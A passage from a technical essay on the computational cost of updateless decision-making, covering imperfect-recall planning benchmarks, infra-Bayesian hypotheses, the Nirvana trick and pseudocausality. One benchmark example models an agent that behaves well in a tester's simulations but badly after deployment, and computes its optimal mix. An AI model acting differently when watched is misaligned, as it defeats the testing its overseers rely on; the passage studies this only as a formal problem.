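Choosing C and X earns 0 and passes the causal test, because the payoff of 5 requires both L and R, and the agent can deviate only once. Choosing R and Y earns 1 and passes both tests. The best policy chooses X and mixes L and R equally, which earns an expected 5/4.

Finding a policy that passes the causal test is probably easier than finding the best policy, but it may still take a long time. Tewolde and colleagues show that when the agent demands exponentially fine precision, the problem is hard for CLS, a class of search problems that continuous local improvement can solve, though not necessarily quickly. The problem also belongs to CLS if the agent can easily compute a lower bound on how often it visits any information set it can reach. In that case, it cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt. At coarser precision,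 gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises expected utility, finds such a policy in time polynomial in 1/ε.

This saving has a drawback for updateless choice, because a policy that passes the test can be much worse than the best one. Finding the best policy that passes is again NP-hard. With several players, a Nash equilibrium may not exist, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), from the same group, finds that deciding whether one exists is hard.

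### Typical instances

An NP-hardness proof shows that no fast method solves every instance, assuming that P and NP differ, but it does not show how many instances are hard. The two-colour game, for example, is easy when the network is a single chain, where each payment depends on the answers for two neighbouring points. The agent can work along the chain, keeping the highest total so far for each colour of the current point. Each new line requires four sums, so the total time grows in proportion to the length of the chain, although the number of policies doubles with every point.

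Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested planning methods on 61 generated problems with imperfect recall. In one family, a tester simulates an agent, possibly several times, and deploys it only if it behaves well in every simulation. In their simplest example, the agent earns 10 for bad behaviour after deployment and 1 for good behaviour, and bad behaviour in a simulation ends the game with 0. The tester runs up to two simulations, deciding on each with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves well with probability *g*, its expected utility is

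(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²) · (10 − 9*g*).

The best policy behaves well about 55 percent of the time and earns about 2.43. Always behaving badly earns 2, and no small change improves on it. Gradient ascent ends there if it starts with *g* below about 0.02, but it can climb to the best policy from any higher start, so a random starting point usually leads to the best policy in this example.

The other two families consist of random trees and of searches in which the agent must forget unsuitable candidates for privacy reasons. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on only 27.9 percent of the 61 problems. It failed beyond about 100,000 points in the simulation trees and 20,000 in the others. The other methods tested were gradient methods and regret matching. Regret matching tracks how much better each action would have done than the agent's current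 mixture of actions, and favours those with the largest accumulated advantage. One version, RM+, met the convergence criterion on 90.2 percent of the problems. On a simulation tree with about 13,000 points, RM+ took 1 second and Gurobi took more than 4 minutes. RM+ took about 7 minutes on a simulation tree with 4 million points.

These faster methods look for policies that pass the causal test, but they aren't guaranteed to find the best one. They reached the same value as Gurobi in every tabulated case where Gurobi finished, but those problems were all fairly small. On one random tree with about 35,000 points, an unfinished Gurobi run had found a policy worth 1.00, while the best of the faster methods had reached 0.95. The researchers also constructed a problem on which gradient ascent and regret matching both settle on policies arbitrarily far below the best.

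## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses that store the predicted policy

An agent that can represent only ordinary environments cannot directly describe Omega, whose behaviour depends on the agent's whole policy. Infra-Bayesianism instead describes Omega by a set of ordinary environments, each with a different policy as Omega's prediction. If the agent's reward is high enough whenever the prediction is wrong, the worst environment for any policy is the one with the correct prediction, and the agent makes the updateless choice. But the set has as many environments as there are policies.

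### The Nirvana trick

Fixing the policy input of a policy-dependent environment *e* to some policy ρ gives an ordinary environment, *e*(ρ), which behaves as though Omega had predicted ρ. The agent's real policy then affects what happens only through the agent's actions. The hypothesis consists of *e*(ρ) for every ρ.

This set alone gives the wrong answer in counterfactual mugging because some of its members contain false predictions. If the agent pays on tails, the worst member is the one where Omega predicted refusal. The agent then gets nothing on heads and loses 10 on tails, for an expected utility of −5. If the agent refuses, its expected utility under the worst member is 0, so it chooses to refuse.

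Diffractor and Vanessa therefore add a rule to every member. If the agent takes an action that differs from the one ρ prescribes at the current history, it attains Nirvana, a state of very high or infinite reward. With infinite reward, the expected utilities are:

| Agent's policy | Omega predicted paying | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | ½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = 45 | ½ · 0 + ½ · ∞ = ∞ | 45 |
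| Refuse on tails | ½ · 100 + ½ · ∞ = ∞ | ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0 | 0 |

In both rows the worst case is the correct prediction, so the agent compares 45 with 0 and pays.

The same reasoning applies to other problems. An agent with policy π never contradicts the prediction in *e*(π), so its worst case is at most EU(π). In any other member, the agent has infinite expected utility if it has some chance of reaching a history where its action contradicts the prediction. If every wrong prediction carries such a chance, then

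min over ρ of EU(π, *e*(ρ)) = EU(π),

and the policy with the best worst case is the updateless policy π\*. A wrong prediction can also keep the agent away from every history that would expose it, as in one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Pseudocausality is the condition under which this does no harm.

The trick also works for a fallible predictor. Each member then contains a perfect prediction followed by random errors, and the agent reaches Nirvana only by contradicting the perfect prediction. If Omega is right with probability *p*, the worst case in counterfactual mugging is 50*p* − 5 for paying and 50(1 − *p*) for refusing. Paying is better when *p* exceeds 0.55, the same threshold as in the direct calculation.

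If Omega is a perfect predictor, the Nirvana trick leaves the payoffs the agent actually receives in Newcomb's problem unchanged. The trick assigns infinite reward to an agent that takes only the opaque box after Omega predicted it would take both, whereas in the original problem that agent finds the box empty. A perfect Omega never makes this error, so the infinite reward affects only how the agent evaluates its policies. The trick doesn't explain why an agent should treat the prediction as correct, because it builds that assumption into the hypothesis.

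### Infinite reward and maximal reward

With infinite reward, even a tiny chance of exposing a wrong prediction rules that prediction out. But this version fails for agents that randomize. An agent that takes every action with positive probability has some chance of contradicting any deterministic prediction, so its expected utility is infinite in every member of the set. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore allow only deterministic policies. If the agent consults a random number generator, the hypothesis can specify whether Omega can read it.

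In the other version, Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward at every later step (1 if rewards range from 0 to 1). Diffractor and Vanessa consider this version more elegant and more closely tied to learning theory, but it covers fewer decision problems. If the agent is unlikely to expose a wrong prediction, or can expose it only in the distant future, the reward may be too small to make up for the harm the prediction causes.

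Suppose Nirvana is worth 100 in counterfactual mugging, the same as the best ordinary outcome. With a fair coin, an agent that pays expects ½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = 45 if Omega predicted correctly and ½ · 100 = 50 if it did not, so the correct prediction is the worst case. If the coin lands tails only one time in ten, paying is worth 0.9 · 100 − 0.1 · 10 = 89 under the correct prediction and 0.1 · 100 = 10 under the wrong one. The wrong prediction is then the worst case, so the agent values the game at 10 instead of 89. It still prefers paying to refusing, which is worth 0, but it would accept 20 to skip the game.

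Repeating the game corrects this error. If Nirvana pays 100 in every later round, an agent that always pays has a one in ten chance per round of exposing a prediction of refusal. The chance that such predictions go unexposed for 50 rounds is only about 0.5 percent. Over a long enough series, these false predictions are better for the agent than correct ones, so an agent that gives enough weight to later rounds values paying at close to 89 per round.

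### Contradictions as missing probability

The fifth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introductory series, gives a newer version from 2025 that needs no special observation for Nirvana. It uses contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. Gelb interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction, here the agent acting against a prediction that the hypothesis treats as correct.

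Gelb's agents minimize loss on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected loss under a contribution θ is

E_θ[*L*] = Σ θ(*x*) · *L*(*x*), summed over all outcomes *x*.

Missing probability adds nothing to this sum, so a contradiction has the same effect as a loss of 0, the best possible result. In a single episode, this is equivalent to a Nirvana that gives the maximum ordinary reward.

A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the zero contribution, which assigns no probability to any outcome. If the set includes one contribution, it also includes every other contribution that assigns no more probability to any outcome than the first does. The agent judges a policy by the largest expected loss in the set. The smaller contributions can't increase this maximum, because lowering probabilities never raises expected loss.

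Gelb uses these sets to build a supra-POMDP. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has a state that changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent's observations may not reveal the full state. A supra-POMDP replaces the single probability distribution for each transition with a supracontribution, and the agent plans for the worst contribution in it.

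For a policy-dependent environment, each state is a pair (ρ, *h*), where ρ is the predicted policy and *h* is the history so far. The process starts with an empty history, and ρ can be any policy. The hypothesis gives no probabilities for the different values of ρ. Transitions follow three rules:

- If the agent takes the action ρ(*h*) before the end of the episode, ρ stays the same. The environment's probabilities for policy ρ determine the next observation *o*, and the new state is (ρ, *ho*).
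- If the agent takes any other action before the end of the episode, the transition contains only the zero contribution, and all the probability on that path disappears.
- At the end of the episode, the history becomes empty and ρ can again be any policy.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent acts once, so the two possible predictions are "opaque box only" and "both boxes". An action that differs from the prediction is a contradiction. If the action matches the prediction, taking only the opaque box leads to a million dollars and taking both boxes leads to 1,000 dollars. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to receiving the million and a loss of 1 to receiving the 1,000.

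| Agent's choice | Loss if Omega predicted the opaque box only | Loss if Omega predicted both boxes | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 0 | 0, by contradiction | 0 |
| Both boxes | 0, by contradiction | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore takes only the opaque box and gets the million. No path ends with both the million and the extra thousand, an outcome that causal decision theory's argument for taking both boxes relies on. An agent that plays Newcomb's problem many times, with this process as one of several hypotheses, must learn to take one box if its average loss is to approach the lowest possible under this hypothesis.

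For counterfactual mugging with stakes of 10 and 100, the losses are 0 for receiving 100, 10/11 for receiving nothing, and 1 for paying 10. A paying agent has an expected loss of 0.5 if Omega predicted paying. If Omega predicted refusal, its expected loss is about 0.45, because the heads branch contributes ½ · 10/11 and the tails branch disappears. Its largest expected loss is therefore 0.5. A refusing agent has an expected loss of 0 if Omega predicted paying and 10/11 if Omega predicted refusal, so its largest is 10/11. These worst cases correspond to utilities of 45 and 0, as before.

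### XOR blackmail

Newcomb's problem does not distinguish the trick from evidential decision theory, because both recommend taking one box. They differ in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. In XOR blackmail, the agent's house has a 1 percent chance of a termite infestation that would cost a million dollars. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. He sends a letter asking for 1,000 dollars if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay.

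An agent that would pay receives the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99 percent of the time, while an agent that would refuse receives it only when there are termites. The letter has no effect on the termites, so paying wastes 1,000 dollars. An evidential agent that has received the letter pays anyway, because paying is evidence that the house is sound. Causal decision theory recommends refusing.

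Gelb sets the loss at 1 for the termite damage, 0.001 for paying the blackmailer and 0 for losing nothing. The expected losses are:

| Agent's policy | Blackmailer predicted paying | Blackmailer predicted refusal | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 · 0.001 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 · 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 · 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

A wrong prediction removes the probability of any outcome in which the agent's action contradicts it. If the agent pays but the blackmailer predicted refusal, the letter arrives only with termites, and paying then contradicts the prediction. This removes 0.01 of the probability and leaves 0.99 on the outcome where nothing is lost. If the agent refuses but the blackmailer predicted paying, the letter arrives only without termites, so the contradiction removes 0.99 and leaves only the 0.01 for termites without a letter.

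The agent refuses, which is also the updateless answer. Refusing costs $10,000 on average, while paying costs $10,990.

### The size of the hypothesis

With two actions and two observations, there are 7 histories and 128 policies at horizon 3, so Gelb's process has 128 · 7 = 896 states. At horizon 5 it has 31 · 2^31, or about 6.7 × 10^10. These counts leave out completed histories, which Gelb's worked examples also include as states. Including them would bring the total at horizon 3 to 1,920.

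The state counts match the size of the table for a general policy-dependent environment, because each state holds the next-observation probabilities for one policy at one history. The construction thus moves the double-exponential growth from the search to the size of the hypothesis. Even a planner whose running time was linear in the number of states would take time double-exponential in the horizon.

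Planning by direct enumeration is slower with this hypothesis than with the original environment. The agent must search for the worst prediction for each policy, which takes 128² = 16,384 evaluations in total at horizon 3 and 2^62, or about 4.6 × 10^18, at horizon 5. At a billion evaluations per second, horizon 5 would take 146 years, compared with 2 seconds for exhaustive search over policies in the original environment. If the agent already knows that the correct prediction is always the worst, it can evaluate only that prediction for each policy, which is equivalent to the original exhaustive search.

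Removing Nirvana from the theory doesn't make the hypothesis smaller. Diffractor and Vanessa regard belief functions as more fundamental than sets of environments. In its simplest form, a belief function assigns each policy a set of probability distributions over histories. It can represent a single policy-dependent environment without Nirvana, but it still needs an entry for every policy.

### Planning when the prediction is hidden

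The agent sees the observations but not the predicted policy. An agent that could see the prediction would do best to contradict it. In counterfactual mugging, it would refuse on tails if Omega had predicted paying and pay if Omega had predicted refusal, and its loss on tails would be 0 either way. No policy can do this, because the agent sees only "tails" in both cases and must choose the same action.

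Backward induction over the histories that the agent can see also fails. At the tails history, paying has a loss of 1 if Omega predicted paying and 0 if Omega predicted refusal. Refusing has losses of 0 and 10/11 in the same two cases. The agent would refuse because the worst-case loss is 10/11 rather than 1, but the expected loss of refusing over the whole game is 10/11 instead of 0.5.

This calculation is wrong because it treats tails separately from heads. For an agent that pays, the worst prediction on tails is that it pays, but under the same prediction it receives 100 on heads. If the agent took the worst prediction separately on each branch, it would combine a loss of 10/11 on heads with a loss of 1 on tails, and would expect a loss of about 0.95 from paying. This combination cannot occur, because Omega makes one prediction for both branches. The agent must therefore evaluate its actions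 on both branches together.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes a planning algorithm for processes with a finite horizon, but it applies to supra-MDPs, where the agent sees the state, whereas Gelb's model of Omega requires hidden states. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also argues that policy-dependent environments call for evaluating policies more directly, instead of only learning values for actions.

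### Predictors that consult few histories

Many predictors don't need the whole policy. If Omega always consults the same *k* histories, all predicted policies that agree at those histories produce the same environment. The state can then store *k* predicted actions instead of a full policy. With two possible actions at each history, there are 2^*k* combinations.

The agent may act freely at histories the predictor doesn't consult, so the state must also record the agent's past actions if they affect later observations. At horizon 5, there are 341 possible sequences of past actions and observations. A hypothesis whose predictor consults three histories therefore needs at most 8 · 341 = 2,728 states, instead of 67 billion.

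This also makes planning faster. For each of the 2^*k* sets of answers, the agent fixes its actions at the consulted histories. This leaves an ordinary environment, which it can solve by backward induction. It then keeps the best of the resulting policies. This gives the exact updateless policy, because every policy agrees with one of the sets of answers. The agent doesn't need the Nirvana trick, since it only considers policies that make the prediction true.

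Counterfactual mugging has *k* = 1. Fixing "pay" gives 45, fixing "refuse" gives 0, and the agent has nothing else to decide. With three consulted histories at horizon 10, the method makes at most 8 · 349,525 comparisons, or about 2.8 million. Each further history that Omega consults doubles the number of comparisons. At a billion comparisons per second, 20 consulted histories would take about 6 minutes and 50 would take about 12,000 years.

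Kosoy and Appel's conditions on hypotheses restrict predictors differently, by requiring that changes to what the policy does in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the conditions allow an Omega that fills the box only if it predicts that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not an Omega that requires the agent to do so forever. This helps guarantee that an optimal policy exists, but it doesn't make planning computationally easy, because within those 100 rounds the environment can depend on the policy in any way.

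A predictor may also consult only a few histories at a time but many in total. For example, in the game built from a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, each reward depends on three predicted answers, but the predictor may consult any of 100 histories. A state that stored all the answers could take 2^100 values.

A hypothesis for this game can be much smaller if it postpones the predictions until chance has drawn a clause. It then allows any prediction of the agent's answers for the clause's three variables. The agent sees the name of one of these variables, drawn at random, and answers. If the answer contradicts the prediction, the agent receives infinite reward. Otherwise, it receives 1 if the predicted answers satisfy the clause and 0 if they don't. A wrong prediction is contradicted with probability at least 1/3, so the worst case is always the correct prediction. Not counting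 the final payoffs, the hypothesis needs 1 + 400 + 3,200 + 9,600 = 13,201 states.

The size of this hypothesis grows in proportion to the number of clauses, but planning with it is still NP-hard because each policy's worst-case utility equals its expected utility in the original game.

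## The pseudocausality condition and what it saves

The Nirvana trick can fail if a wrong prediction keeps the agent away from every history that would show the prediction is wrong. The agent may then earn far less than the updateless policy earns. Pseudocausality is the condition that rules out this loss. We can use it to identify which problems an infra-Bayesian agent can solve, but it does little to reduce the computation needed to solve them.

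### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. One always holds 1,000 dollars. Omega puts a million dollars in the other if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A policy now has two entries, one for seeing that box empty and one for seeing it full. "Two/one" means taking two boxes if it is empty and one if it is full.

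An agent whose second entry is "one" finds the box full and gets $1,000,000, while one whose second entry is "two" finds it empty and gets at most $1,000. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. The table gives the loss for every combination of actual and predicted policy, and (c) marks the cases where the agent contradicts the prediction.

| Agent's policy | Predicted one/one | Predicted one/two | Predicted two/one | Predicted two/two | Largest loss | Loss if Omega predicts correctly |
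|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One/one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (c) | 1 | 0 |
| One/two | 0 (c) | 1 | 0 (c) | 0 (c) | 1 | 1 |
| Two/one | 0 | 0 (c) | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Two/two | 0 (c) | 0 (c) | 0 (c) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The agent rates two/one and two/two equally, at 0.999. If it chooses two/one, Omega fills the box and the agent gets a million dollars it did not expect. If it chooses two/two, it gets $1,000. One/one also earns the million, but the agent ranks it below two/two.

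The error comes from the prediction "two/two" in the third row. Omega leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The two policies differ only at a full box, which the agent never sees, so it cannot contradict the prediction. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the box is empty every time. An infinite reward for contradictions doesn't help either, because the agent has no chance of collecting it. Gelb notes that a learning agent can do well by the standard of this hypothesis regardless of what it would do with a full box, and that it learns to expect an empty one.

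In another version, Omega leaves the box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then one/two, which takes only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Omega therefore fills the box, and the agent takes both for 1,001,000 dollars. The infra-Bayesian agent finds this policy. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, the agent sees the empty box, takes it alone and contradicts the prediction.

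Both versions involve a perfect predictor and a history that may never occur, so neither feature explains the failure. When Omega reacts to the agent's choice at an empty box, the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to prevent that situation. A wrong prediction makes the situation occur, so the error becomes visible. When Omega reacts to the choice at a full box, the agent gives up 1,000 dollars in a good situation to make that situation possible, and a wrong prediction keeps the agent from reaching it. Diffractor and Vanessa identify the second case as the one where perfect predictors cause trouble.

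### The condition and the theorem

Let *C*(π) be the set of all complete sequences of actions and observations in which every action is the one π prescribes. The observations can be anything. Let supp(π) be the set of sequences that have positive probability when the agent follows π and Omega predicts it correctly. A problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π\* such that, for every policy π,

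if supp(π) ⊆ *C*(π\*), then π is also optimal.

In words, no suboptimal policy differs from π\* only at events to which the suboptimal policy gives probability zero.

The full-box version fails this test. Its optimal policies are one/one and two/one. Under two/two, the box is always empty and the agent takes both. Two/one prescribes the same action there, yet two/two is not optimal. One/one fails in the same way because of one/two. Counterfactual mugging passes because the coin lands tails half the time, and an agent that then refuses to pay departs from the optimal policy. Newcomb's original problem, XOR blackmail and the empty-box version also pass.

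To see why the condition works, suppose the agent follows π\* but Omega predicted some other policy π. If the agent has no chance of contradicting this prediction, everything happens as it would if the agent followed π. Pseudocausality then implies that π is optimal, so the agent loses nothing from the wrong prediction. The agent must therefore have a positive chance of contradicting any wrong prediction that makes it worse off.

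That chance may be small, so the theorem concerns an agent that faces the problem repeatedly. Gelb weights each episode by γ times the weight of the one before, and lets γ approach 1, so that distant episodes count for more and more. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, the lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP converges to the lowest loss in the original problem. Any family of policies, one for each γ, that is optimal for the supra-POMDP in this limit is then also optimal for the original problem.

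The proof relies on a finite set of policies to predict. Every prediction that raises the loss of π\* has a positive chance of contradiction, and because the set is finite, these chances have a positive minimum. Each harmful prediction therefore removes at least that fraction of the remaining probability, and almost none is left after many of them.

### Four classes of hypothesis

The term "pseudocausality" comes from a classification of hypotheses that Diffractor and Vanessa published in 2020. Appel reworked it in 2021 and described each class by what a state of the world must contain. He now thinks the earlier version had too many technical conditions.

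A hypothesis is causal if a set of ordinary environments can produce it, possibly with Nirvana as one of the observations. In Appel's version, the state is a rule that gives the next observation for every sequence of past actions and observations. The agent affects the outcome only by feeding actions into this rule, and every action has a well-defined result.

In a pseudocausal hypothesis, the state is a destiny, a complete sequence of the actions the agent will take and the observations it will receive. If the agent takes the next action in its destiny, the next observation follows, and any other action leads to a contradiction. The state doesn't include the agent's policy, so a predictor may be wrong about that policy. Adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into an equivalent causal one.

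Acausal hypotheses allow outcomes to depend on the policy in almost any way, provided that changes to the policy's behavior in the distant future have little effect now. The state contains the policy as well as the destiny, so predictions cannot be wrong. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor and a full-box rule is an example. Diffractor and Vanessa prove that an agent with an acausal hypothesis built from a single policy-dependent environment follows updateless decision theory exactly.

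Surcausal hypotheses allow these cases to be represented as a set of environments again. They label some Nirvana events as possible even though their probability is zero, and treat that probability as infinitely small. Since Nirvana has infinite value, an infinitely small chance of it is enough to keep the prediction "two/two" from being the worst case for an agent that would take one full box. Every acausal hypothesis has a surcausal equivalent.

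Pseudocausal hypotheses still allow a kind of non-causal influence, and counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are both pseudocausal. Appel pointed this out to correct a reader whose draft summary of the 2021 post said that pseudocausal hypotheses exclude influence through the agent's policy. An action can be correlated with the past or with other branches, and the agent can exploit this by acting so that bad outcomes would be inconsistent. In counterfactual mugging, paying on tails is inconsistent with an Omega that predicted refusal, which is how paying secures the 100 dollars on heads.

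### A predictor that makes mistakes

A small amount of noise makes the full-box version pseudocausal. Suppose that when Omega predicts the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one, it still fills the box with probability ε. If Omega wrongly predicts this of an agent that would take only the full box, the agent sometimes sees a full box and can contradict the prediction by taking only that box.

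The largest possible payoff is now 1,001,000 dollars, so Gelb rescales the losses to 0 for that amount, α = 1/1,001 for 1,000,000 dollars, β = 1,000/1,001 for 1,000 dollars, and 1 for nothing. Two/one remains better than two/two in the actual game as long as ε is below 0.999. With ε = 0.01, two/one earns 1,000,000 dollars per episode, while two/two earns 11,000 dollars on average.

In a single episode, the two policies still have the same worst-case loss, (1 − ε)β, or 0.989 for ε = 0.01. This occurs when Omega predicts two/two. The box is then empty with probability 1 − ε, and both policies have loss β. With probability ε the box is full. In that case the two/two agent collects everything, for a loss of 0, and the two/one agent contradicts the prediction, which also counts as a loss of 0.

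Over several episodes, they come apart. A contradiction removes the whole path on which it occurs, including the losses from all other episodes. If Omega makes the false prediction in *k* out of *m* episodes and predicts correctly in the rest, a fraction (1 − ε)^*k* of the probability survives. The mean loss per episode for two/one is

(1 − ε)^*k* · [(*k*/*m*) · β + (1 − *k*/*m*) · α].

More false predictions make the bracket larger but leave less probability to multiply it by. The excess over α, the loss with correct predictions, is at most (*k*/*m*)(1 − ε)^*k*. This is largest when *k* is close to 1/ε, where the surviving fraction is about 1/*e*, with *e* ≈ 2.718. The excess is therefore never more than

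1/(*e* · ε · *m*).

For ε = 0.01 this bound is 36.8/*m*. The next table compares it with the exact worst case.

| Episodes | False predictions in the worst case | Worst-case mean loss | Excess over α | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.988 | above 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.902 | above 1 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.365 | 0.368 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.0369 | 0.0359 | 0.0368 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 0.0037 |
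| 100,000 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0004 |

The worst-case loss of two/two stays at 0.989 however long the series lasts, because that agent never contradicts the prediction. Two episodes are enough to break the tie, since two/one then has a worst-case loss of 0.979. But the agent's estimate of what two/one is worth comes close to the true value only after several thousand episodes.

The excess eventually disappears. Correct predictions also cause a small loss, α per episode, and each false prediction reduces the total loss across all episodes by one percent. With 98,901 or more episodes, this reduction outweighs the harm a single false prediction could do, so the worst case contains only correct predictions.

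When predictions are fixed in advance, the same calculation gives a bound for any pseudocausal problem if we replace ε with *q*, the smallest chance of contradicting a harmful prediction in one episode. In counterfactual mugging with a coin that lands tails one time in ten, *q* is 0.1 and the bound is 3.7/*m*. One unit of loss on the utility scale is 110 dollars, so an agent that expects 1,000 rounds undervalues each round by at most about 40 cents.

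As an alternative to repetition, Appel describes making contradictions worth more relative to ordinary outcomes. In his example, an agent dies and is judged by the Egyptian god Anubis, who decides whether to admit it to the afterlife by predicting what it would do there in a situation of probability ε. A wrong prediction could get the agent devoured, and the small chance of contradicting the prediction later does little to make up for that risk if a contradiction is worth only as much as the best ordinary outcome.

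His graded condition, *x*-pseudocausality, compares these two quantities. For simple hypotheses, it requires

probability of a contradiction ≥ *x* · (change in outcomes caused by the wrong prediction)

for every pair of actual and predicted policies. The change is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a contradiction is worth 1 and all ordinary utilities lie between 0 and *x*, wrong predictions leave the value of every policy unchanged. The noisy box game with ε = 0.01 satisfies the condition for *x* = 0.01. With ordinary utilities scaled down to this range, a false prediction of two/two gives the two/one agent at least 0.01 · 1 = 0.01, as much as the best ordinary outcome, so the agent evaluates the policy correctly in a single episode. With a perfect predictor, no positive *x* works.

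The noise can also come from the agent. In a construction by Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent occasionally does the opposite of what it intends, and Omega knows when this will happen. If Omega wrongly believes that the agent intends to take both boxes, it fills the box only in episodes where it expects this reversal to make the agent take one. The agent then sees a full box and intends to take only that one, which contradicts Omega's belief about its intention. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes act against its own plan.

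### Pseudocausal problems can still be hard

Gelb's theorem identifies which policies are optimal but doesn't bound how long it takes to find one. A short derivation shows that two of the hard problems described earlier are pseudocausal.

A problem satisfies pseudocausality if every history has positive probability under every policy. Any policy that differs from π\* then does so at some event of positive probability, so the "if" part of the condition never applies to it. One example is the game built from a 3-SAT formula in which the agent has to answer for one randomly drawn variable of the clause, because every variable in the formula can come up whatever the agent's policy. Finding the best policy in this game is NP-hard, so pseudocausality alone can't make planning fast unless P equals NP.

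It also covers an environment that tosses a fair coin at each step and at the end rewards only an agent with one particular policy. At horizon 10, a search that can only test policies may still need almost 2^1023 tests. The agent would also need many episodes to make its worst-case estimate accurate. A wrong prediction may differ from the agent's policy at a single history of nine tosses, which occurs once in 512 episodes on average. The bound on the excess loss after *m* episodes is then about 188/*m*, so guaranteeing an excess below 0.01 takes about 19,000 episodes. Each step added to the horizon doubles this number.

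Pseudocausality does allow a smaller set of states. Where Gelb's supra-POMDP needs about 67 billion states at horizon 5, Appel's version needs only destinies, of which there are 4⁵ = 1,024. The hypothesis is then a set *D* of probability distributions over destinies, and the worst-case loss of a policy is

max over μ in *D* of Σ μ(*h*) · *L*(*h*), summed over all destinies *h* in *C*(π).

The sum leaves out destinies outside *C*(π) because the agent would contradict them. The formula contains no predicted policy, but *D* generally needs a separate distribution for each prediction that leads to different outcomes, which in the worst case means one for each of the 2^31 policies. The list of distributions then contains the information that Gelb stores in the states, and a planner still has to handle all of it.

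### A linear program for a few environments

Planning becomes much faster if a hypothesis consists of a short list of *K* ordinary environments and the agent may randomize. A linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, then finds the policy with the best worst case. This result is derived below from the definitions and is not a theorem from the infra-Bayesian posts. The derivation uses the sequence form, a way of writing randomized strategies that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed in the 1990s for games with perfect recall.

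The expected loss contains products of action probabilities, one for each step, and so isn't linear in those probabilities. The sequence form uses the products themselves as variables. For each sequence *s* of past actions and observations and each next action *a*, let *x*(*sa*) be the product of the probabilities with which the agent takes all the actions in *sa*. These variables must be at least 0 and satisfy two kinds of equation:

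- At the first step, the values *x*(*a*) add up to 1.
- After a sequence *sa* and an observation *o*, the values *x*(*saob*), summed over next actions *b*, add up to *x*(*sa*).

For a complete sequence *h*, let *x*(*h*) be the product for the actions in it, and let P_*i*(*h*) be the product of the probabilities that environment *i* gives to its observations. The probability of *h* is then P_*i*(*h*) · *x*(*h*). The planner minimizes a number *v* subject to

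Σ P_*i*(*h*) · *L*(*h*) · *x*(*h*) ≤ *v*, for *i* = 1, …, *K*.

The smallest possible *v* is the lowest achievable worst-case loss. Dividing *x*(*sa*) by the value for the previous action in the sequence gives the probability of taking *a* after *s*.

With two actions and two observations, the program has 682 policy variables at horizon 5 and 699,050 at horizon 10. General algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, so the total time is polynomial in *K* and in the number of sequences, which quadruples with each step. For small *K*, the time therefore grows exponentially with the horizon instead of doubly exponentially. This saving disappears if the hypothesis has a separate environment for each policy, because the program then has 2^31 constraints at horizon 5 and 2^1023 at horizon 10.

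The program scores a randomized policy by its average loss in each environment and takes the largest of these averages. The worst case can therefore depend on the agent's probabilities but not on the actions it happens to sample. Under this rule, randomizing can raise the average reward the agent is guaranteed. Suppose the agent sees one of three objects, drawn at random, with weights 3, 2 and 2, and says "left" or "right". One environment gives a reward equal to the object's weight if the agent says "left", and the other does so if it says "right". The best deterministic policy gives one answer for the object of weight 3 and the other answer for the two objects of weight 2, which guarantees an average of 3/3 = 1. Tossing a fair coin each time guarantees 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

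Planning with deterministic policies can be hard even when there are only two environments. In the same game with more objects, a deterministic policy can guarantee half the total weight only if the objects divide into two groups of equal weight. Deciding whether they do is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. The linear program avoids this because it optimizes over randomized policies.

The scoring rule gives a wrong answer when the environment contains predictors. Counterfactual mugging has two environments, one for each prediction. If the agent pays on tails with probability *p*, its expected loss is 0.5*p* when Omega predicted paying and (10 − 5*p*)/11 when Omega predicted refusal. The worse of these losses is smallest at *p* = 20/21, where both equal 10/21, or about 0.476. This corresponds to a utility of 47.6, more than the 45 that a reliable payer earns. The agent appears to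 gain because it sometimes contradicts the prediction, whichever one Omega made. If Omega instead runs a copy of the agent that randomizes independently, paying with probability 20/21 earns only 45 · 20/21, or about 42.9.

Repetition makes this worse, because the randomizing agent has at least a 1 in 42 chance per round of contradicting whichever prediction Omega made. Over many rounds, the probability that it never contradicts a prediction approaches 0, and so does its worst-case loss. Diffractor and Vanessa avoid the error by allowing only deterministic policies.

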